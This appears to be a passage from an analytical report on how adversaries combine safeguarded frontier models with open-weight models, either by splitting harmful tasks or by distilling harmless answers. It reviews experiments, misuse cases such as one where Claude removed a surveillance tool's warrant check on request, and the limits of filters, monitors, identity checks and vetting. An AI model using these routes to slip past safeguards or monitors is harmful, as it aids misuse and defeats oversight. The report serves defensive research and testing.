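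In a separate case, a researcher working on bird flu used only Claude. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block high-risk biology, so all of the work took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. Pushing a user towards other models reduces the risk only if those models are weaker, and a platform that can switch to a competitor's model may not be limited to weaker ones.

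A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were fake. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas. The company also paid real people to make the apps seem authentic, and a small model from another developer suggested replies for them to send. That model also scored and screened photos. An image model made the profile pictures.

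The models had different skills in this case, and refusals don't seem to have affected which models were chosen. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled, and its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. The extra models made the fraud more convincing and probably cheaper to run, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much. Stolen photographs might have worked as well as generated ones.

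**Surveillance software in Mali.** One subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to design and write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a local language model. One component uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed that component's warrant requirement at the subscriber's request.

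Of the three cases, this one is closest to the pattern in the experiments, with a frontier model doing the difficult engineering and a local model then doing the harmful work. But Claude's part was clearly harmful too, so the case also shows an ordinary failure of safeguards. Anthropic doesn't name the local model or explain why the service wanted one. Secrecy alone would be enough reason for an intelligence service to want a local model, whether or not Claude would have written the dossiers.

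The combination did matter in one respect that the experiments don't measure, because a developer that cuts off access to its model can't undo what the model has already made. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped further design work but had no effect on the system already running in Mali. The Yemeni group had likewise built simulation software that works without Claude.

Threat reports are likely to miss combined attacks in which the frontier model receives only harmless requests, because its developer has little reason to investigate. Anthropic found the biologists' platform because a classifier blocked a request to Claude that a more careful user would not have sent. It acknowledges a similar difficulty with a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods, whose supplier searches and requests for quotes each looked mundane. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore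 weak evidence that combined attacks are rare.

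## Combining models through training

When Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, the finished surveillance system kept running. A ban is just as ineffective once an adversary has used a frontier model to improve their own model. They can collect the frontier model's answers to many harmless questions, train an open-weight model on those answers, and later give the harmful task to that model alone. Kaunismaa and colleagues ran the main experiment on this method, which is called elicitation by fine-tuning.

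Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Here each example is a harmless question paired with the frontier model's answer. The training adjusts the open-weight model's weights to make each successive word of that answer more probable. The model uses the same weights to answer every other question, so getting better at harmless chemistry may also make it better at harmful chemistry. If the adversary starts from a version that never refuses, the fine-tuned model will answer both kinds of question.

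### What the provider sees, and when

| | Combining at the time of use | Combining through training |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider sees | Harmless-looking parts of a harmful task | Harmless questions on a related subject |
| When it sees this | While the adversary works on the task | Before the task begins, perhaps by months |
| What a ban achieves | Stops any further help | Stops further collection, but the trained model keeps working |

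An adversary who splits a harmful task sends parts of it to the provider. With training, the provider may never receive any part of the task, because the training questions don't have to come from it and the adversary sends the harmful request only to a model on their own computer.

A ban can still help if it comes before the adversary has collected enough answers, and it always cuts the adversary off from newer models. Access to newer models matters to some of the companies that collect answers in bulk. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic caught one of them, MiniMax, before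 MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

But providers often don't notice in time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes activity that began in the first week of July. An adversary with one narrow aim would be much less conspicuous than the campaigns in Anthropic's account, the smallest of which involved over 150,000 exchanges. The main experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues used only about 5,000 examples. Some adversaries avoid the provider altogether. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

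The person who causes harm may not have collected any answers either. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says the Chinese company Z.ai tried to distil Claude's capabilities while developing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that did well on split tasks in DecompBench. Z.ai did not immediately respond. If the attempt succeeded, anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets some of the benefit, even if they have never had a Claude account.

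Both big American developers report progress against distillation, but mostly against a different form from the one Kaunismaa and colleagues used. They trained on ordinary answers, which every customer receives. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' article gives that figure in reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden.

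### The experiment

Kaunismaa and colleagues used eight chemical-weapons tasks previously used to evaluate Anthropic's classifiers. The open-weight models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, all altered to never refuse. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry questions. The researchers removed any question about a substance that looked useful for weapons, a precaution a real adversary would have no reason to take, so that an improvement could not come from harmful material that had slipped through.

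They compared this with two other kinds of training on roughly similar amounts of text:

- **The weak model's own answers.** If these helped as much, the training procedure would be responsible and the frontier model unnecessary.
- **Open chemistry textbooks.** If these helped as much, the adversary could rely on public information.

Neither gave more than a small improvement, and some of the results were negative. Claude's answers helped all four models.

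The textbooks cover only high-school and undergraduate chemistry, so they are a weak test of what public sources can do. More importantly, the comparison leaves out a third source of answers, a strong open-weight model. If such a model could teach Llama as well as Claude did, the safeguarded model would add little to the risk.

### Performance gap recovered

The study reports its results as performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak model and the strong one that training makes up:

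PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the score on some test, W is the weak model before training, F is the same model after fine-tuning, and S is the strong model without its safeguards. In a made-up example, the weak model scores 1.0 out of 8, the fine-tuned model 1.8 and the strong model 3.0. Then PGR is (1.8 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0), or 40%.

A PGR of 40% does not mean that the fine-tuned model succeeds at 40% of the tasks or gives working instructions 40% of the time. If working instructions require a score of 3.4, none of these models can produce them. PGR also depends on the strong model used for comparison. Against a newer model that scores 5.0, the same fine-tuned model recovers only 20% of the gap. Because weak models start from different scores, two models with the same PGR may also have gained different amounts.

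### What training added

Of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging 38.8% over the eight tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered the least, averaging 24.7%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B with different training data, always measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training data | Source of the answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless organic synthesis, main set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
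| Harmless organic synthesis, main set | Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Harmless organic synthesis, second set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| Biology | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.9% |
| Inorganic chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.2% |
| Harmful chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |

Within both the Anthropic and OpenAI model families, each new release was a better teacher for Llama. An adversary can get this improvement by repeating the same procedure with the newer model. More examples also helped, but on some tasks the improvement stopped at 500 examples, while on others Llama was still improving at 10,000.

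The 71.1% is measured on a scale where 100% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but the newer Claude 4 Opus supplied the answers. If Opus scores higher than Sonnet on these tasks, Llama recovered less than 71.1% of the gap to Opus, its actual teacher. One task, on which Llama far exceeded Sonnet, also raised the average with a PGR of about 180%. If all eight tasks count equally, the other seven average about 56%.

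Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned models don't match frontier models. They worry that a frontier model may one day be so far above a dangerous threshold that even partial recovery takes an open-weight model over it. In the invented example, a frontier model that scored 7.0 would bring the weak model to 3.4 if the weak model still recovered 40% of the gap. The experiment makes this plausible, because Llama gained about 1.8 times as much from Opus's answers as from Sonnet's. The recovered share would have fallen only if Opus's lead over Llama was more than about 1.8 times Sonnet's. The study doesn't show whether it was, because it measured everything against Sonnet.

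Training on other subjects helped much less. Providers might therefore need to restrict only a narrow area of chemistry to prevent most of the gain, although this would inconvenience chemists who work in that area. How closely a subject is related to that area doesn't fully explain the results, since biology helped somewhat more than inorganic chemistry did.

Harmless data gave Llama about two-thirds of the gain that harmful data did, and Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that safeguards provide some protection. In another test, harmless answers from a system with strict output classifiers recovered 49.0% of the gap, while answers from an unguarded system recovered 47.2%.

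Comparing the two kinds of training data understates what safeguards achieve, though. Someone with an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet would ask it directly instead of training Llama, and would get 100% of its performance, by definition. Training Llama on harmless answers gave only 33.7% or 38.8%. The protection also weakens as models improve. Llama learned more from harmless answers by Claude 4 Opus than from harmful ones by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These two training sets differed in other ways, but that probably doesn't explain a 20-point difference, since the results from Sonnet's two harmless sets were only 5 points apart.

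"Elicitation" suggests that training brings out abilities the model already has. To test whether it also teaches new knowledge, the researchers measured how often Llama's answers took a correct overall approach to four of the tasks. On one task, the share rose from 0% to 11%, so Llama seems to have learned something that nobody had directly taught it. On another, the share fell from 23% to 0%. With 40 answers per task, the rise amounts to only four or five answers, so it is interesting but weak evidence that harmless data can teach harmful facts.

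### How far to trust the scores

The scores are AI models' judgments of the instructions' text. Nobody tested any of the instructions in a laboratory, and no novice tried to use them.

The study used two measures. The older one counts technical keywords that often appear in good answers. The newer one, which produced all the percentages above, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each main step of an answer with the same step in reference answers from other models. To check both measures, experts on chemical weapons compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. The newer measure matched the experts' choices on 88% of the pairs and the keyword count on 75%. Always picking the longer answer would have matched on 72%, so the keyword count is hardly better than measuring length. Kaunismaa and colleagues controlled the length of the answers in nearly all their experiments, which removes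 the most obvious way for training to raise a score without improving the content.

The 88% is reassuring about the overall ranking of answers, but less so about details. The pairs mixed answers from Claude, the original Llama and the fine-tuned Llama, and a judge can easily tell a very good answer from a very bad one. When the researchers had another model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, the newer measure gave a lower score for only 50.9% of the mistakes, and the keyword count did so for 10.5%. In chemistry, a single missed mistake could ruin the whole procedure. If the fine-tuned Llama has learned to write as confidently and in as much detail as Claude but makes more of these mistakes, the 38.8% is too high.

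Some evidence suggests that Llama learned more than style. Training on inorganic chemistry answers helped far less than training on organic chemistry answers, even though the two look much alike. Expert-checked published procedures for harmless substances also scored 4.6 out of 8 on the newer measure, well above Claude's 2.6 and Llama's 0.8, so that measure doesn't simply reward text that resembles Claude's. The keyword count does seem to reward that resemblance, because the published procedures scored level with Llama and far below Claude on it. The 61.5% of the gap that Llama 3.3 70B recovered on the keyword count therefore deserves little weight.

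The experiment is good evidence that harmless answers from a frontier model can improve an open-weight model's harmful ones, but weak evidence about how much. It is even weaker evidence about the risk today, because all four open-weight models date from 2024 and an adversary would now start from a better one. A stronger starting model may gain much less, or nothing, as with GPT-5's help to Qwen3. A developer planning a worst-case test of its own open-weight model would need to measure the gain for that model.

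### Since January 2026

No independent team appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the study. It is not fully independent of the earlier work on combinations, since Erik Jones is an author of both. Several of its authors work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping others from training on Claude's answers, although the results are unflattering to Anthropic's safeguards.

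The closest follow-up is OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may pick up skills that also work for attacks. OpenAI has run an internal study of how such skills transfer. It uses training on what users can normally see as the baseline and measures how much more a model learns from the hidden reasoning. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead studied what the visible answers themselves add.

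It is also unknown whether the effect extends beyond chemistry. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues single out biology as an open question because work in that field may depend more on knowing facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the basic questions as unsolved: when models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, how much data they need and of what quality, and how the answers change as models grow.

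## What a provider can detect

The provider of the frontier model receives requests that look harmless, whether an adversary splits a task or collects answers for training. The provider can check each request by itself or look for patterns across many. There are good theoretical reasons to expect checking each request by itself to fail, and in the main experiment on this approach, a standard filter did little better than chance.

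### Assembling permitted answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made the theoretical argument a year before Jones and colleagues published their experiments. They treat a filter as a rule that divides all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones. It lets a permitted text through and replaces a forbidden one with something like a refusal. Now take a forbidden text, w, made of parts e₁ to eₙ that a structure S holds together:

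w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

If every part of a forbidden text is permitted on its own and the user asks for each in a separate conversation, the filter has nothing to block. For example, the separate functions of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can be ordinary, and the user can combine them afterwards. Isaac Asimov described much the same loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, when several robots each did something that seemed innocent and together poisoned a person.

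The argument fails if taken to the extreme of single letters. Any useful model has to write letters, including those in a ransomware program, but someone who can put them in the right order already has the program. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and recommend judging the risk case by case, because the user has to know the structure and what to ask for.

The argument also depends on the filter not seeing the user's other conversations, so it is strong against filters that check one text at a time and much weaker against a provider that keeps conversations and compares them. The only guaranteed defense the paper describes is to limit a model to approved inputs and outputs and check every combination in advance, which would turn the model into a large lookup table and might be unreasonably expensive. Failing that, Glukhov and colleagues want providers to treat misuse as a computer security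 problem and use access controls and user monitoring to reduce a risk they can't eliminate.

### A limit on leakage

In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues work out what a provider would have to guarantee instead. They use their leakage measure, which tracks how far a model's answers raise an adversary's belief in the dangerous answer. The provider passes everything the model writes through a mechanism that can change or withhold it. The mechanism meets a limit, ε, if no single question leaks more than ε on average. For k questions, they prove that

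total leakage ≤ kε + D

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another, given the dangerous fact. With ε at 0.1 and D at zero, twelve questions can leak up to 1.2. That is slightly more than the leakage when an adversary goes from guessing among four options to 90% confidence in the right one. A limit that looks strict for one question can be loose for twelve.

D is zero if the dangerous fact determines every answer, apart from independent random noise. Otherwise D can account for everything the answers reveal together. Suppose the dangerous fact is a four-digit code. One answer gives the last four digits of the sum of the code and a random number, and another gives the random number. Neither reveals anything about the code alone, so both meet a limit of zero, but together they reveal all of it. The inequality still holds, but it offers no protection because D is so large.

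The guarantee requires knowledge that providers don't have. They would have to know which questions are malicious, which answers to them are dangerous, and what adversaries might believe beforehand. They would also have to know k, but an adversary with a second account can ask k more questions. The formula fixes all k questions in advance, but in the same paper's attack, the adversary can ask three questions, read the answers and then ask three more. Because ε limits an average, a mechanism can stay within the limit while occasionally revealing everything.

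### What the limit costs honest users

To show that such a mechanism is possible, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a survey method that protects respondents' privacy. The mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank the rest of the time, where

t = ε / L

and L, which is larger than ε, is the most that any one question can leak on average. If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, users get an answer 5% of the time. If the provider wants the 0.1 to cover all twelve questions, they get one answer in 240 requests. Honest users receive blanks just as often as adversaries do, so the model's usefulness falls by the same factor.

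No company would sell that, but the paper also has a theorem about every mechanism that meets the limit. It states that what an honest user can learn from an answer is at most the sum of three amounts:

- the limit, ε
- what somebody who knew the answer to the malicious question would still not know about the honest one
- what the answer reveals about harmless answers to the malicious question

For a person who wants a cake recipe, the second amount is large, so the bound does not restrict them. For a charity worker who wants to warn elderly people about common scams, it is close to zero, because a competent fraudster already knows all about those scams. The charity worker can then learn little more than ε unless the answer also steers fraudsters towards something harmless. The bound is set by the most restrictive malicious question, so adding questions to the forbidden list can tighten it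 but never loosen it.

The theorem therefore rules out a mechanism that treats everyone alike, leaks almost nothing to adversaries and still answers honest questions about the same facts. Better filters won't remove this limit. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on usefulness, and Glukhov and colleagues don't test any such mechanism on a model, so how much usefulness would be lost in practice is unknown.

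The mechanism also receives only the question and the model's answer, with no information about who is asking. A provider that can tell the charity worker from the fraudster can refuse only the fraudster. One that keeps records could answer freely until a user's total came near the limit, which would spare people who ask only occasionally. Neither approach is easy, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

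### Filters and user histories

Brown and colleagues tested both kinds of detection. They used sub-questions of their own benchmark questions as harmful requests and sub-questions of WMDP questions as harmless ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

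The single-request filter was Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. For user-level detection, Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests each. A trained version of Llama Guard selected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a model then labelled the user based on those requests together.

| Detector | What it judged | AUC on split tasks |
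|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Single requests | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard, trained on such requests | Single requests | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard, trained on such requests | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | Single requests | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

Jailbreaks were easier to catch, with an AUC of 0.71 before training and 0.89 after. Request history barely helped the small model but helped the larger one a great deal, probably because using it requires reasoning about how the requests fit together. These gains were smaller when users adapted to the monitoring.

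The experiment makes detection easier than it would be for a real provider, because Brown and colleagues trained the filter on a fifth of the requests that the attack produced, which a real provider wouldn't have. The filter may also have identified harmful requests by traces of GPT-4.1's wording, since GPT-4.1 had rewritten the questions behind them but not those behind the harmless requests. On the other hand, the test is harder than real life because its honest users ask about hazardous biology, which most customers never do. Both detectors are also old, and a current model might analyse a user's history much better.

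Refusals could provide further evidence. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0% of the sub-questions it received, and GPT-5 answered 48.3%. An adversary who sent GPT-5 twelve sub-questions would typically get no answer to about six, and a provider could count those failures. How much this helps depends on which model splits the task. In the preprint of *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues report how often safety filters flagged an attack of about six questions. When Mistral 7B split the task, the filters raised roughly one flag for every three attacks. When Llama 3.1 8B did, they raised one for every nine attacks in chemistry and about one for every 33 in biology.

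Several monitors from 2026 look beyond a single user's history. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes one that groups related activity from different accounts. Once a group passes a threshold, a language model reads the conversations together and decides whether they form a misuse campaign. The paper tests the monitor on simulated attacks hidden among many harmless coding sessions. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor for traffic that a provider can't trace to particular users, and claims substantially better results than earlier detectors.

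Detection depends on how a monitor uses its record as well as on how long the record is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that simply received more history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it. *Magnet* (2026) applies a similar idea to capabilities that build up over separate sessions. It also reports that splitting tasks did not meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 in the two scenarios it tested, which should temper the alarm about split tasks.

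Anthropic's Clio tool groups millions of snippets from conversations to find coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues note that its developers have published no figures on how well it detects such abuse, so outsiders can't compare it with the monitors above.

### When almost everyone is honest

Even a very good monitor runs into trouble when few users are malicious. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a monitor catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. These are invented figures, and generous ones. Among a million users, it produces the following:

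| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged users, about 0.9%, are malicious. In general, with b as the share of malicious users, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of flagged users who are malicious = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

A provider that blocked everyone the monitor flagged would cut off 111 honest customers for each malicious one. To lower that ratio to one to one, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%.

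The best result from Brown and colleagues, an AUC of 0.86, is far below that of the monitor in the example. An AUC alone doesn't determine the two error rates, but if suspicion scores for honest and malicious users follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in the example would have an AUC of about 0.995. Under the same assumption, an AUC of 0.86 means catching about 21% of malicious users at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Catching 90% of them would mean flagging about 40% of honest users.

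False alarms do less harm in human review than in automatic bans, because a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time instead of cutting off a customer's access. At ten minutes each, the 10,089 cases would take one person about 42 working weeks, and would expose the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. If the reviewers, like the monitor, caught 90% of malicious users and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, they would end up with 81 malicious users and about 100 honest ones. That list is much more accurate, but still not accurate enough for automatic bans. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. This is doubtful for split tasks, because the reviewers read the same harmless-looking requests and may misjudge a biologist's project just as the monitor did.

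Providers can make monitoring more useful by applying it where misuse is more common. If one in 100 users of a sensitive service is malicious, about 48% of the same monitor's flags are correct. Providers can also respond more mildly to flags, as Anthropic does when it lets an older model answer a blocked request. A monitor whose flags are wrong 99% of the time may be good enough to trigger that kind of response, or a request for more information, but not a ban.

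### What no single provider sees

All these figures apply to attacks that pass entirely through one company. In the attacks that Jones and colleagues studied, the adversary sends the openly harmful request, which would be the easiest to detect, only to the weak model on their own computer. If the adversary uses several frontier models, each provider gets only some of the harmless requests and can't tell how many others there were.

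Accounts also don't reliably identify individual people. One person can hold several accounts, and one account can serve many people, as with the platform through which dozens of life scientists used Claude. A provider that treats such a platform as a single user may mistake unrelated projects for one suspicious project, or miss a suspicious project among the others. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this problem by keeping the visible traffic the same and varying only whether one group or several unconnected people sent it.

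### Identity checks

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary could move between accounts, but they argue that creating new accounts takes money and effort, that switching may look unusual, and that providers could require stronger proof of identity or payment. Banks in the United States and the European Union already have to verify their customers, and AI companies might be able to build on those checks.

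They cite the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, as evidence that action against accounts works. The case is reasonable evidence that bans can interrupt an attack, but weaker evidence that providers can link accounts, because Anthropic did not explain how the group had divided its activity among them. The thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns suggest that well-funded organisations can afford new ones. Identity checks would probably do more to stop individuals.

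A provider can also use identity checks to learn who a user is, but not what the user intends. The consultant in Mali was a subscriber, and proving his identity would not have made his requests less harmful. An adversary with no record of misuse could pass a check and then ask only harmless questions.

For everyone else, the main drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and an identity check attaches a legal name to those conversations. Thieves could steal the records and governments could demand them. People who lack the right documents would lose access, and journalists or dissidents might stay away. These harms are hard to justify for every user when perhaps one in 10,000 is malicious, but easier to justify if checks apply only to a small set of sensitive capabilities.

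### Vetted access

Frontier developers already restrict some capabilities in this way, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI planned to do with the most advanced cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Under these restrictions, the usefulness theorem's main assumption, that the provider treats all users alike, no longer holds.

Vetting works best when the capability is dangerous in itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. It is less effective against attacks that combine models, because the adversary can get the hard but harmless part of the task from the public model. To prevent this, a provider would have to restrict harmless work as well, as Anthropic already does with Fable's biology classifiers.

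Such restrictions hinder legitimate researchers. A university or a large security firm can apply and wait, but a student, a volunteer who maintains open-source software or a scientist in a country that the provider doesn't serve may have no realistic way to get access. Some of them will turn to open-weight models, which no provider monitors. Approved customers can also share their access, so a provider has to know who is using an account as well as who applied for it.

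Vetting makes a monitor's alarms less reliable because a smaller share of the remaining users are malicious. Suppose that screening keeps out 95 of the 100 malicious users in the earlier example and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones. Five malicious users would remain among about 900,000, and the same monitor would be right about once in 2,000 alarms. But vetting also tells the provider what each approved customer claims to be working on. Comparing a customer's requests with that claim should be a better test than asking whether the requests look suspicious in general.

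### Sharing between companies

If an adversary divides work among several providers, each provider has only part of the record. Some information already reaches competitors through published reports, such as Anthropic's on misuse and OpenAI's on a distillation campaign. Other companies can learn from these reports what to look for, but the reports come out too late to stop a particular user. OpenAI's report appeared almost three months after the campaign began.

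One way to share information faster is for companies to exchange details of accounts they have banned, such as payment information, so that a banned user can't start again with another company. This needs little data and intrudes only modestly on privacy if a person has confirmed each case. But it would mostly catch people who had already made an openly harmful request to one of the companies. An adversary who sends only harmless requests gives no company a reason to ban them, so the shared data wouldn't include them.

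To catch that adversary, companies would have to pool information about users who are only slightly suspicious, which is dangerous because so few users are adversaries. If the provider in the example shared its whole list of flagged users, 9,999 honest people could lose access to several companies' models because of one company's mistake. Pooling the conversations themselves would make detection more accurate but would put a huge amount of private and commercially sensitive text in one place. Business customers would object, and competition authorities might too.

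As a compromise, one company could ask the others about a user after its own reviewers had found serious grounds for concern. The others could reply only with whether they had similar concerns. The companies would need a reliable way to recognise the same person, which brings back the drawbacks of identity checks, and honest users would need a way to challenge mistakes. The arrangement would still cover only the companies that joined it, and it would not detect use of the weak model on the adversary's own computer.

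## How to test combinations of models

A tester can run both halves of the attack and measure the result, even though a provider can't see the requests that an adversary sends to a model on their own computer. This is harder than testing one model, because the result depends on which other models the adversary has, how the adversary splits the task and how much effort they can put in.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

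OpenAI did part of this testing before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable adversary could. They assumed the adversary had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss until it almost never refused requests. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

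OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own o3. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the existing risk, which contributed to its decision to go ahead.

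The study by Wallace and colleagues is a useful precedent because it compares the new model, gpt-oss, with what an adversary already has. It deals with split tasks only indirectly. For biology, they treated the performance of a version of o3 that doesn't refuse as an upper limit on what an adversary could get from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting the task. They didn't test gpt-oss and o3 working together on a task.

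The upper limit holds if o3 is at least as good as its partner at every part of the task. Otherwise, the pair can outperform both models. Suppose a task has two parts, and o3 succeeds at the first 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, while gpt-oss succeeds at the first 50% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Each model alone would complete the whole task 45% of the time, but together they would complete it 81% of the time if each did the part it was better at. Since gpt-oss rarely scored above o3, the limit was probably close to correct, but a direct test of the pair would have been better evidence.

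The researchers also didn't give the rival open-weight models the same extra training. They acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do. It therefore makes gpt-oss's contribution look larger than it was, which biases the result against OpenAI's reassuring conclusion. They say that combining gpt-oss with other language models is one method that might have raised its scores.

In an experiment that resembles combining models through training, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to hacking challenges from an internal predecessor of o3. Its scores did not improve, whereas Kaunismaa and colleagues found gains in chemistry. The likely reason is that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of weak general skills, such as managing its time and tools, which OpenAI had already trained extensively.

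### Choosing the harm and the end point

The tester should choose a specific harm and define success before running any tests. A program can check whether the models changed the bank details on an invoice in a simulated company without leaving a record, but "helps with cybercrime" is too vague to check. If success means producing a text, such as a set of instructions, the tester needs graders, and experts in the subject should check a sample of the answers without knowing which models produced them.

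The harmless stand-ins that developers often use for dangerous tasks are unsuitable for testing combinations of models, because a safeguarded model will usually answer them when asked directly. Wallace and colleagues used four internal biology tests, and gpt-oss refused often on only one of them.

A combination test needs tasks that look harmful enough for the new model to refuse, in a setting where completing them hurts nobody. Simulated workplaces like the one in *Hidden in Plain Sight* work well for fraud and data theft. Safe tasks are harder to design for biology and chemistry, because a realistic question may itself be dangerous to publish. Brown and colleagues share their biology questions only under controlled access, which protects the public but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

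The tester should keep some tasks that the partner model can already do, unlike Brown and colleagues, who kept none, because a test of what a release adds has to count the cases where the adversary didn't need the released model.

### Choosing the partners and the adversary

A reasonable starting set of partners would include:

- the best open-weight model for the task, with its refusals removed
- a small open-weight model that runs on an ordinary computer
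- any specialised tool that suits one part of the task
- another company's frontier model
- an older model from the same developer, if customers can still use it.

Testers can easily forget specialised tools. In the image experiment by Jones and colleagues, a version of Stable Diffusion built for editing altered DALL-E 3's pictures. A tester who tried only general-purpose chatbots would have missed that attack.

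Removing the partner's refusals matters for both the baseline and the attack. The table shows how four large open-weight models performed on Brown and colleagues' biology questions, alone and with a safeguarded model answering six sub-questions.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
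| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

The four partners' scores in the first column differ by up to 39 points, but their scores with either safeguarded model differ by no more than 7. Llama and Kimi scored low alone partly because they refused questions, and an adversary can remove those refusals.

The tester then has to set the adversary's skill, time and budget. The budget should cover requests to the safeguarded model, computing, human labour and the number of attempts, which can matter a great deal. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They point out that someone searching public code for flaws could feasibly make that many tries, while someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

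Simulating two or three fixed adversary profiles, each with a different budget and skill level, would be more useful than simulating one average adversary who doesn't resemble any real one. A test that assumes a million-dollar budget is a poor guide to what a novice with a laptop could do, and a pair of models that helps the novice may add nothing for an expert.

### The runs

With these choices made, the tester runs the same tasks under several conditions.

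| Condition | Who does the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | The new model alone, then each partner alone | Single-shot baseline |
| Split task | The new model alone, then each partner alone | Single-model decomposition baseline |
| Combination | The new model with each partner | The attack itself |
| No-frontier control | The partners together, with tools and public sources | What an adversary can do without any frontier model |
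| Replacement | An older frontier model with each partner | What this particular release adds |

The control without the frontier model needs as much care as the two controls that Kaunismaa and colleagues ran in chemistry. If the combination gets twelve sub-questions and several attempts, the other models should get them too when they are tested without the frontier model.

The replacement condition can reverse a conclusion. In the table above, adding GPT-5 raises the score by 10 points compared with Qwen2.5 72B alone. But Gemini 2.5 was already available when OpenAI released GPT-5, and all four partners did better with Gemini than with GPT-5. On this one test, the experiment detected no gain from GPT-5's release for an adversary who could already use Gemini 2.5.

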